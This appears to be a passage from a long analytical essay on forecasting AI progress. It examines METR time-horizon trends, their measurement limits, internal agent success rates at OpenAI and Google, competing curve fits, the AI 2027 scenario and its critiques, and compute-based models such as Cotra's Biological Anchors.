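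This matters for the extrapolation because nobody knows how difficulty changes with task length beyond 30 hours. If ability keeps growing as it has and the old relationship between length and difficulty holds, reaching 2,000 hours takes 2 years at the 105-day rate. It takes 3.7 years if each doubling of length above 30 hours adds twice as much difficulty as before, and 1.1 years if it adds half as much. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why longer tasks should follow the old relationship, and a standard METR fit would not reveal if they stopped following it.

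*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) takes the objection further, arguing that no measure of AI capability has a unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the thermometer. The same history is a straight line in ECI points and an exponential in hours, so it makes little sense to ask whether AI itself is improving exponentially. This is a good reason to distrust claims that AI has made a giant leap or a small step. It is less of a problem for forecasts that AI will complete a named kind of task by a named date, because they can turn out true or false whatever the scale.

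### The end of the task set

METR's chart has stopped because its tasks are no longer hard enough for the latest models. Since May 2026 it has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which requires failures as well as successes, and by January it already had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Even then, the uncertainty was large. METR estimated 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 percent interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. This was an improvement on the older tasks, which had put the top of the range at 21 hours. The earlier estimate for the same model was 4 hours 49 minutes, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

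METR named a later report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Models released since Mythos Preview, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are not on the chart, so forecasters who want a horizon for them have to infer one from other scores. Naam cites Benjamin Todd's estimate that the best available AIs can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which is longer than any task METR has used. Todd based the estimate on an index that Anthropic keeps of its own models.

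Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive, since somebody has to spend a week or more on each attempt at a 40-hour task. Reliability is even harder to measure. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost none of them faulty. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, no AI could score above 98 percent, and METR would have to report a 99 percent horizon of zero for every AI. Yet Kwa also says that some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more, because mistakes in them are serious or hard to spot.

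The horizon also varies widely between kinds of work. In a follow-up study, METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa puts the coffee-making horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about two minutes. In some areas, how long a task takes people hardly predicts whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite weak relationships in video understanding and across a broad range of office work. We therefore can't treat the date when AI reaches a 2,000-hour horizon in software as the date when it can do most jobs.

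### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones, and METR has evidence that benchmark scores therefore overstate what models can do. METR's *Notes* describe a test in which maintainers of software projects reviewed code that AI agents had written for a popular benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the code, although all of it had passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

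In autumn 2026 two AI companies published figures from their own daily work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), released in September, used an AI classifier to estimate how long the tasks that researchers gave to coding agents would take a person, and to judge whether the agents succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July. However, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the last six months needed at least one human intervention, and the figures leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out, under human direction, well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The interventions suggest that this work depends heavily on that direction.

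In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that the success rate of agents working on their own had risen between March and October from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded on 79 percent of requests to monitor a training run, 35 percent of requests to launch one, and 25 percent of requests to write code for the systems that serve finished models to users. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

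The second company, Google, concludes in its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), that AI is automating some parts of AI research but has not significantly accelerated the whole process.

Naam used both companies' data to argue that the benchmark trend is badly misleading. Naam estimates the horizon, the length of task that agents complete with 80 percent success, at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from ECI scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, or roughly 6 and 9 hours. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of very fast progress, overestimated the horizon by a factor of more than 100. Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the METR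 trend or the scenario implied.

A large gap alone would not discredit the trend. Thirty-three-fold is five doublings, so if the ratio stayed fixed, performance on real work would lag the benchmark by about a year and a half with a doubling every 105 days, or three years at the old rate. Part of the gap may also come from different human baselines. METR's contractors come to each task without background knowledge, like a new employee, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced researchers, that difference could reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. METR has long warned that its time horizons do not describe work by people who already know the project.

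A widening gap would be much worse for the forecasts, because their slope would be wrong as well as their level. OpenAI's published figures allow a rough check. If the typical task is 2.8 hours long in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one (the geometric midpoints), then METR's logistic curve, drawn through the two success rates for each month, gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, slower than METR's recent rate but faster than its original one. The 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, which fits Naam's account. The 80 percent figures are less reliable, however, because they lie far below the two-to-eight-hour range that the data cover.

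Both results can be true if the agents improved mainly on long tasks while something else, such as unclear requests or broken tools, kept them from succeeding reliably on short ones. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed on almost nine in ten of the others to reach 80 percent overall, and a better model can do little about the impossible ones. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this problem, but the right size for it is uncertain, and when the curve is shallow, a small change in the adjustment can move the 80 percent point a long way.

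OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved. Handing over harder work would hide some of the progress, while learning to hand over only suitable work would exaggerate it. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids this problem but is less realistic. Naam's comparison is strong evidence that benchmark hours shouldn't be read as hours of unsupervised real work, but five months of data from one company are much weaker evidence of how fast the real figure will grow.

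Agents with short 80 percent horizons can still be useful. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. An agent that fails on most half-day tasks can still save a lot of time if a person can quickly spot and discard the failures. The 80 percent horizon is a better guide to when AI can work without someone checking its work than to when it starts to speed up research.

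## Has the pace of AI progress stayed constant?

Forecasts that frontier models will reach a time horizon of one working year in 2028 or 2030 assume that the doubling time stays constant. Researchers have also fitted lines that steepen partway through, S-curves that flatten, and curves on which each doubling comes sooner than the last. Depending on which curve is fitted to the same data, models could reach the one-year horizon in 2027 or never reach it.

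### A steeper line since 2024

In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures of capability: the ECI, METR's 50 percent time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. The others included a line with one bend, several curves that steepen gradually, and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024.

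Epoch AI fitted its curves to the logarithm of the time horizon, so an exponential curve here means that the horizon's doubling time keeps shrinking.

The researchers used expanding-window cross-validation to score the curves by how well they predicted later results from earlier ones. For the time horizon, they first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and measured its errors on later models. They then added one more model, refitted the curves and measured the errors again, repeating this to the end of the record. They had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cut-off.

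The single straight line was not the best fit on three of the four measures. The pair of lines fit best overall, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and improving roughly two to three times as fast as the others. But several of the gradually steepening curves fit nearly as well on any one measure. Epoch AI is therefore confident that progress sped up but can't say precisely how fast AI is now improving.

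Epoch AI's list of ECI scores shows both the jump and the steeper slope. The best score rose 6.5 points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, then 10 points in the seven months to OpenAI's o1, then 11.7 points in the eleven months to Gemini 3 Pro. That is about 5.5 points a year before reasoning models and 13 a year after them, with the jump in between. The early rate is uncertain, since the error range on GPT-4's score alone runs from 115 to 133.

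The date of the change is also uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, and growth in the time horizon by 40 percent in October 2024. April 2024 is five months before o1-preview came out, so either reasoning models are only part of the explanation or the data aren't precise enough to date a break to within half a year. Epoch AI concedes that "reasoning models" is a loose label, because over the same few months developers also began letting models compute for longer on each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning.

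The winning curve also benefited from hindsight. In January 2024 nobody could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because there weren't any. Cross-validation tests whether a curve's fitted numbers hold for later data, but the researchers chose which curves to test in 2026, when they already knew what had happened. Anyone extrapolating today has the same problem with kinds of models that don't exist yet.

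### Work that a program can check

On WeirdML, a single straight line fit the data best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers have not trained models for the benchmark's conditions, which allow only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The test could also easily have missed a real change in pace, because the WeirdML record has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

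The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works particularly well. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. A program can run code or compare a number with the right answer, but it is much worse at judging whether a research plan is promising or a report is useful to the person who asked for it. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks also favor programming and mathematics, because their builders need tasks that a machine can mark. Developers may therefore have sped up progress on exactly the kind of work that researchers can measure.

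Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offers some evidence for this. It estimates that AI's 50 percent horizon is around 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, and considers a gap of well over 100 times plausible. The author had expected a gap of about four times. A 20-fold gap is 4.3 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every 105 days. METR's own tasks are already scored automatically.

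It is harder to say how far the speed-up extends to ordinary work. The same author thinks horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than METR's, and that this gap isn't growing quickly. Naam found a much larger gap that was widening. His use of 80 percent horizons may explain part of the disagreement.

### The case for an S-curve

METR considered an S-curve in its first study of time horizons and put the inflection point far in the future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and estimated that the inflection point was 6 June 2025. By their estimate, growth had already passed its fastest point when the paper appeared eight months later.

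A curve of this type is at exactly half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection date with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in their data, so the fitted ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours.

How well each curve fits depends largely on how error is measured. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizon itself, so a five-minute miss counts the same for GPT-5 as for GPT-4, whose entire horizon was 8.5 minutes. The early models therefore hardly affect the S-curve, and its shape comes almost wholly from the last year or so of data. Measured in minutes, the S-curve typically misses by about 5 and METR's exponential by about 18, but METR never tried to minimise that kind of error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the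 comparison isn't fair, and that they tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it.

Their second model has more of an argument behind it. It treats capability as the product of two technologies:

$$h(t) = \gamma_1\, b(t)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(t)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, $b$ is the ability of the base model and $r$ is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for models that don't reason. The constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set how much each contributes. Both $b$ and $r$ are S-curves, with fitted inflection points in November 2024 for $b$ and June 2026 for $r$.

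Two S-curves multiplied together can look like one exponential, because the second speeds up as the first levels off. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for any number $k$ of evenly spaced S-curves, each representing a technology. The product first grows as $e^{kx}$, where $x$ is time. Its growth rate drops as each technology matures, and it levels off after the last one. Extrapolating the exponential therefore assumes a steady supply of new breakthroughs.

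Like Epoch AI's account of 2024, Ge and colleagues' account has reasoning models speeding progress up again. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models keeps rising steadily, whereas Ge and colleagues' curve flattens.

The next models went well past the paper's first curve. Claude Opus 4.5 was already out when the paper appeared but wasn't in its data. METR originally estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, which is slightly above the curve's ceiling, but the estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with the curve. Mythos Preview's horizon of 16 hours or more is too far above the ceiling for uncertainty to explain. METR's revised tasks raised its estimate for GPT-5 by about half, but raising the ceiling in proportion brings it only to about seven hours.

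The two-part model was little more accurate. It roughly follows METR's original exponential until July 2026. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5 gives a time horizon of just under 7 hours for that month on the old tasks, or about 10.5 hours on the new ones. Mythos Preview had passed both figures by May. Nobody can use METR's chart to test the plateau that the model predicts after July, because the chart stops at 16 hours.

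Astral Codex Ten ranks the paper first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", ahead of forecasts that solar installations were about to level off and repeated United Nations projections that falling birth rates would. That's a bit harsh, because Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible, said they weren't offering a rigorous forecast, and wanted to show how fragile existing forecasts were. Their own curve also failed, which illustrates that fragility. The failure rules out a ceiling of a few hours, but not one of a few hundred.

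### *AI 2027* and the shrinking doublings

The AI Futures Project took the opposite view in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, an earlier forecast by the project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, was accurate enough that a reader who missed its date could have mistaken it for a slightly garbled history of the next four years. Kokotajlo's own median was already 2028 when the scenario came out.

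The story was based on a model that forecast when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task their best engineers can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolated METR's 80 percent time horizon until it reached the length the forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need. One forecaster put that length at six weeks and another, Eli Lifland, put it at ten years.

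They gave some 40 to 45 percent of the probability to a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ and each later one is shorter by a fraction $\alpha$, then $n$ doublings take

$$T_0\left[1 + (1-\alpha) + \dots + (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right] = \frac{T_0}{\alpha}\left[1 - (1-\alpha)^n\right]$$

The total time taken by any number of doublings never exceeds $T_0/\alpha$. With the central values of $T_0$ = 4.5 months and $\alpha$ = 10 percent, that limit is 45 months. A horizon that starts at 15 minutes reaches 38 hours after two years and about five working years after three, then becomes infinite at 45 months. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, it would be 10 hours after two years and 64 hours after three.

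A computational physicist who blogs as titotal criticised the model in detail in June 2025. Titotal's main objection was that nothing in the data favoured its superexponential curve over the many others that also grow faster than an exponential. To show this, titotal fitted METR's eleven data points with that curve and with another three-parameter curve of titotal's own, and the two fitted about equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

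Titotal also noticed that the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on $T_0$ and $\alpha$, not on the starting horizon. A Reddit user reset the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still put the most likely arrival of superhuman coders in mid-2026. The forecasters replied that the speed of doubling should depend on the length of the horizon, not the date, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also slow the first doubling. That's a fair answer. Under their rule, the climb from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes would take about 160 years. The rule also makes the forecast depend even more on how fast doublings shorten, which the original model fixed at 10 percent with no uncertainty.

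The forecasters defended the curve mainly with a conceptual argument. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon on METR's definition, since no human task is too long for it. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of computing and research, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point. Lifland added that long tasks repeatedly use the same few skills, such as planning, breaking work into parts and catching mistakes. An AI that has learned these well enough for a 1,000-year task should therefore need little more for a 2,000-year one, whereas going from one minute to two depends more on scattered specialist knowledge.

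Titotal wasn't persuaded, partly because shorter tasks come with more worked examples to learn from. Late on the curve, the horizon also grows from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, which is too little time to add enough hardware, data or training to explain the increase.

If the forecasters are right, the curve must bend upwards somewhere, but their argument doesn't show where. Lifland guessed that the effect becomes substantial for tasks that take weeks to months, and METR has no tasks that long. Nobody has therefore measured the part of the curve that matters most to the forecast, and the forecasters granted that the recent speed-up was weak evidence of an upward bend.

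Other objections were about plain mistakes, and titotal was mostly right about these. The second method was supposed to start with a curve fitted to RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, but the code never used the fit, and each forecaster had entered a date by hand instead. In the model, AI also speeds up AI research, from 1.1 times the unaided pace at the start to 8.5 times once superhuman coders arrive. The speed-up was calculated between those points by multiplying it by the same factor at each step. Extended backwards, that calculation implies that AI tools were slowing researchers down in 2022. Lifland had meant to multiply the speed-up minus one, which gives a speed-up of 1.87 at the halfway point instead of 3.06.

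Fixing that bug alone pushed the forecast for superhuman coders about nine months later. All the corrections from titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few from the forecasters themselves, moved the median from the time-horizon method with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent. The project paid each critic $500 and kept defending the superexponential curve. It later said it should have given that curve more weight.

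### Four revisions in a year

By the end of 2025, events seemed to support the critics. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported Kokotajlo as saying that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his prediction was now around 2030. The project's new model forecast superintelligence in 2034, but the project later moved its forecasts earlier.

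The project had by now replaced the superhuman coder with a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. These are the medians for it, with the time left from each forecast in brackets:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 (4 years) | early 2032 (6 years) |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 (2.2 years) | mid-2030 (4.2 years) |
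| August 2026 | November 2027 (1.2 years) | January 2030 (3.4 years) |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why the forecasts moved in April. METR had revised its tasks, new models had stayed on the fast trend, and the forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also cut the 80 percent horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, that cut brings the date forward by six months without any change in the trend.

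In August, the forecasters switched to extrapolating coding uplift, a measure they preferred (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The forecasters subtract one, so that zero means no help, and assume that the result grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's figures were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. After subtracting one, getting from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

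The end point is clearer than with time horizons, but the starting point is uncertain. A METR study measured uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low, while Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4. The same calculation gives spring 2030 if it starts from 1.04 and autumn 2027 if it starts from 4.

Uplift, time horizons and company revenue all gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But Kokotajlo supplied the guesses for all three, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The spread between forecasters, who all used the same model, is more informative. Their 10th percentiles for the Automated Coder are within five months of each other, in the first half of 2027, but their 90th percentiles are April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Brendan Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland.

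The project has also compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. Later data raised this to about 75 percent in July, and in August they gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. That is a good record for a detailed scenario of very fast progress, and much better than its critics expected.

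The average combines measures that differ widely, though. A critic at Second Thoughts objected that it relies heavily on benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift, which is central to the scenario, stood at 17 percent of the predicted level. The reply was that the leading companies' revenue has since exceeded the prediction. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but weaker evidence that AI is speeding up research, which the scenario's fast ending depends on.

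In November, METR's study of Anthropic provided evidence about research. The forecasters interpret it as showing that AI alone was multiplying the company's pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent. Lifland and colleagues now estimate that AI's contribution to the pace is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

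The forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. This is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, and Lifland's median for it had been about 2030. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

Several simple extrapolations support the 2027 date, but they don't agree closely. Extending staff estimates of AI's help gives mid-2028. A straight line through AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. The project's full model gives February 2027 if the forecasters keep only the simulated futures that match the November speed-up. When they also require a match with an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moves later, because the speed-up tends to grow more slowly in the remaining futures. It isn't surprising that one extra data point shifts the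 date, since the record of AI speeding up AI research is only about a year long.

Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why their model's predictions had been so far off, but reached no firm conclusion. Thezvi suspects that many people now revising their timelines are making updates they should have made months earlier, and worries that some have gone too far.

### How soon the curves come apart

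Each curve in the table starts from a 16-hour horizon in spring 2026, with a doubling time of 105 days. The S-curve levels off at 256 hours, 16 times the starting value. On the superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, as in *AI 2027*.

| Months later | S-curve | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47 hours | 53 hours | 56 hours |
| 12 | 109 hours | 178 hours | 266 hours |
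| 18 | 182 hours | 595 hours | 2,050 hours |
| 24 | 228 hours | 1,990 hours | 40,100 hours |

After six months, the highest curve is only a fifth above the lowest. METR's 95 percent interval for a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, ran from about half the central estimate to more than double it. Measurements that noisy can't distinguish the three curves over six months, which is also the period over which Epoch AI ranked its candidates. The situation in December 2026 is roughly the same. Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best current models is a little below all three curves, and an error of a few dozen percent would put it on any of them.

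A short record can still rule out some possibilities. Epoch AI's test is strong evidence against a single constant rate since 2023 on the measures that sped up, and Mythos Preview's result ruled out a ceiling at four or five hours. Both possibilities would have produced results far from those observed. The record can't yet rule out a ceiling at 256 hours or doublings that shorten by a tenth, because either would make almost no difference to the results of models already tested.

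A short record also makes it hard to tell a one-time jump in progress from a lasting speed-up, because the first few models after a jump look just like the start of a faster trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that, going by released models alone, one could argue Mythos Preview was a one-time jump. The case for a lasting speed-up at Anthropic became much stronger once METR added the company's unreleased models, so an outsider working from public data would have had reason to stay undecided.

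More data will eventually show which curve is right, but perhaps too late to be useful. The exponential and superexponential curves differ by a factor of only 1.5 after a year, which is within the error for one model, and by a factor of more than three after 18 months, when the superexponential curve has already reached a working year. Anyone who wants to know sooner has to reason from causes, such as how much computing power developers can still add and how much of the research AI can take over.

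## Do forecasts based on computing power do better?

Forecasters who reason from causes usually start with computing power. They assume that AI will reach a capability once somebody can afford enough computation to train it. They estimate how much computation that requires and how fast the affordable amount is growing, then calculate when it will be enough. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* defends this focus by arguing that better algorithms and more data matter mainly because they let developers use more computation.

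Counting operations alone would miss a good deal of progress, because methods improve too. Forecasters therefore count effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result with a third of the operations, effective compute triples although nobody has bought a chip. In a forecasting model from 2023, Epoch AI multiplies spending, operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. Their yearly growth factors multiply in the same way:

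$$g = g_{\text{spending}} \times g_{\text{operations per dollar}} \times g_{\text{algorithms}}$$

If developers can afford $C_0$ today and the capability needs $T$, the gap closes after $\log(T/C_0)/\log g$ years.

Suppose developers could afford 10<sup>23</sup> operations in 2020, about what GPT-3 took, and reaching the target takes 3 × 10<sup>34</sup>. Suppose also that spending doubles every two years, growing 1.41-fold a year, and that operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each double every two and a half years, growing 1.32-fold a year. Effective compute, the product of all three, then grows about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.39 powers of ten. At that rate, the gap of 11.5 powers of ten closes after 29 years, in 2049.

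### Biological Anchors

Those inputs resemble the main ones in *Biological Anchors*, researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report. Cotra wanted to know when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Nobody knew how much compute that would take. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that some finite amount is enough and made six guesses about the amount. Epoch AI summarises them as follows:

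| Anchor | What it counts | Median requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-like network, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Training a brain-like network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
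| Long horizon | Training a brain-like network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

"Horizon" here means the amount of experience a network needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse, which is different from METR's time horizon. Feedback is immediate for a network that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that learns to run a company. Slower feedback means the network needs more experience for each lesson, and so more compute. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the forecast.

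To estimate how much computing power would be available, Cotra assumed that spending on a single training run would never exceed 1 percent of the largest country's GDP, and that chips would stop getting cheaper after a millionfold improvement. The resulting forecast gave an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

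Critics have criticized the anchors, which look like the weakest part of this method. The evolution anchor, for example, roughly adds up the neural computation of nematodes, which is a strange way to forecast a technology. But Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the answer. At 2.5-fold growth a year, even a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only 2.6 years. As with time horizons, an error in the growth rate matters more.

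### The report card

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Cotra's forecast, and in a later model by Tom Davidson, with data that Epoch AI had collected since. According to Astral Codex Ten, both forecasters were close on spending and on the price of computation. Neither had allowed for longer training runs. Higher spending, cheaper computation and longer runs together raised training compute 3.6-fold a year.

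Both forecasts greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. They predicted that efficiency would improve by about 30 percent a year, but it tripled each year, which brought growth in effective compute to 10.7-fold a year.

The effect on the date is easy to see by changing one rate at a time in the example above.

| Growth in training compute | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Target reached |
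|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | 1.3× | 2.5× | 2049 |
| 1.9× | 1.7× | 3.1× | 2043 |
| 1.9× | 3× | 5.6× | 2035 |
| 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.8× | 2037 |
| 3.6× | 3× | 10.7× | 2031 |

Correcting the algorithms alone brings the date forward by 14 years, and correcting compute alone brings it forward by 12. The compute correction is this large, even if Cotra was nearly right about spending and prices, because Cotra expected spending to climb quickly until 2025 and then slow down, while the last two rows extend the fast growth into the 2030s. This is probably also why Astral Codex Ten gives the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected as 3.6-fold a year rather than 2.5. We can't tell from the period up to 2025 whether Cotra was wrong to expect a slowdown after it.

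Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from one study, by Hernandez and Brown, of six image-recognition systems. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match AlexNet, a famous system from 2012, fell 44-fold, halving every 16 months, which is a gain of 1.7-fold a year. Cotra then lowered this rate, reasoning that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI, which nobody had yet trained.

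The table's second row uses the study's rate without that adjustment and gives 2043. So the adjustment made the forecast about six years later, and the choice of evidence added another eight. Astral Codex Ten explains that measured algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between tasks, and is slow on easy ones where researchers have already found the simple improvements. Matching a system from 2012 had become an easy task. Cotra had written that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on.

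Some critics noticed the problem early. The blogger Nostalgebraist mentioned in passing how much depended on a forecast from one paper about image classifiers. With two more years of data, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster. Hobbhahn also objected that the model used single values for core growth rates instead of ranges. With ranges, Cotra would have put more probability on early dates. She gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those now typical.

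Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method because he expected new paradigms that no multiplier on compute could represent. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such paradigm had arrived by early 2026. But Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. This is a good argument, because a calculation of when existing methods would suffice gives something like a latest date, and the further away that date is, the less plausible it is as a central estimate.

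### Davidson's feedback loop

Cotra's model took its growth rates as inputs, so AI had no effect in it on the speed of AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Davidson's 2023 model kept Cotra's way of setting the training requirement but divided software and hardware research into many tasks. In Davidson's model, AI takes over more of these tasks as effective compute grows, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow faster still.

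Davidson mainly studied how fast that last stretch would go. Astral Codex Ten reports that he forecast about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of all jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The feedback also moved the median date for AGI, but only from 2053 to 2043.

Crox made two changes to Davidson's model, which then predicted full automation of the economy around 2030. Using Epoch AI's growth rates alone moved the date from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from cutting the assumed training requirement from 10<sup>36</sup> operations to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup>, though Astral Codex Ten credits the faster growth. Crox based the lower requirement on a guess that AI could already do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks in 2024. That guess was much harder to check than the growth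 rates, which can be compared with new data each year.

Astral Codex Ten finds the corrected date reassuring because it matched what most people in the field believed by then. That agreement is weak support, since those people have seen the same data.

### Other ways to set the requirement

Epoch AI's 2023 forecasting model is based on how well language models imitate human text, rather than on comparisons with the brain. The imitation improves with more training compute, at a rate that researchers can measure. As it improves, a judge has to read more text to tell it apart from an expert's. Epoch AI estimated how much training compute would make a language model's output indistinguishable from an expert's over roughly the length of a scientific paper. An AI that good could presumably do scientific work.

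The calculation gave a median of 2029, with a 10 percent chance by 2025 and a 90 percent chance only by 2084. The median looks far better today than Cotra's, but it came three years later, after ChatGPT. One of the main inputs, how much more text a human judge needs than a perfect one, was also little more than a guess. Epoch AI's internal poll gave a median of 53 times as much, with a 15th to 85th percentile range of about 10 to 290.

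A forecast can also look good for the wrong reasons. Kurzweil's much cruder calculation from 1999 gave the same year.

More recently, the AI Futures Project used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. This replaces a speculative comparison to evolution with measured data, but the forecast then depends on the same extrapolation of time horizons that compute models were supposed to improve on. It is also subject to the same doubts about what a horizon of months or years would mean.

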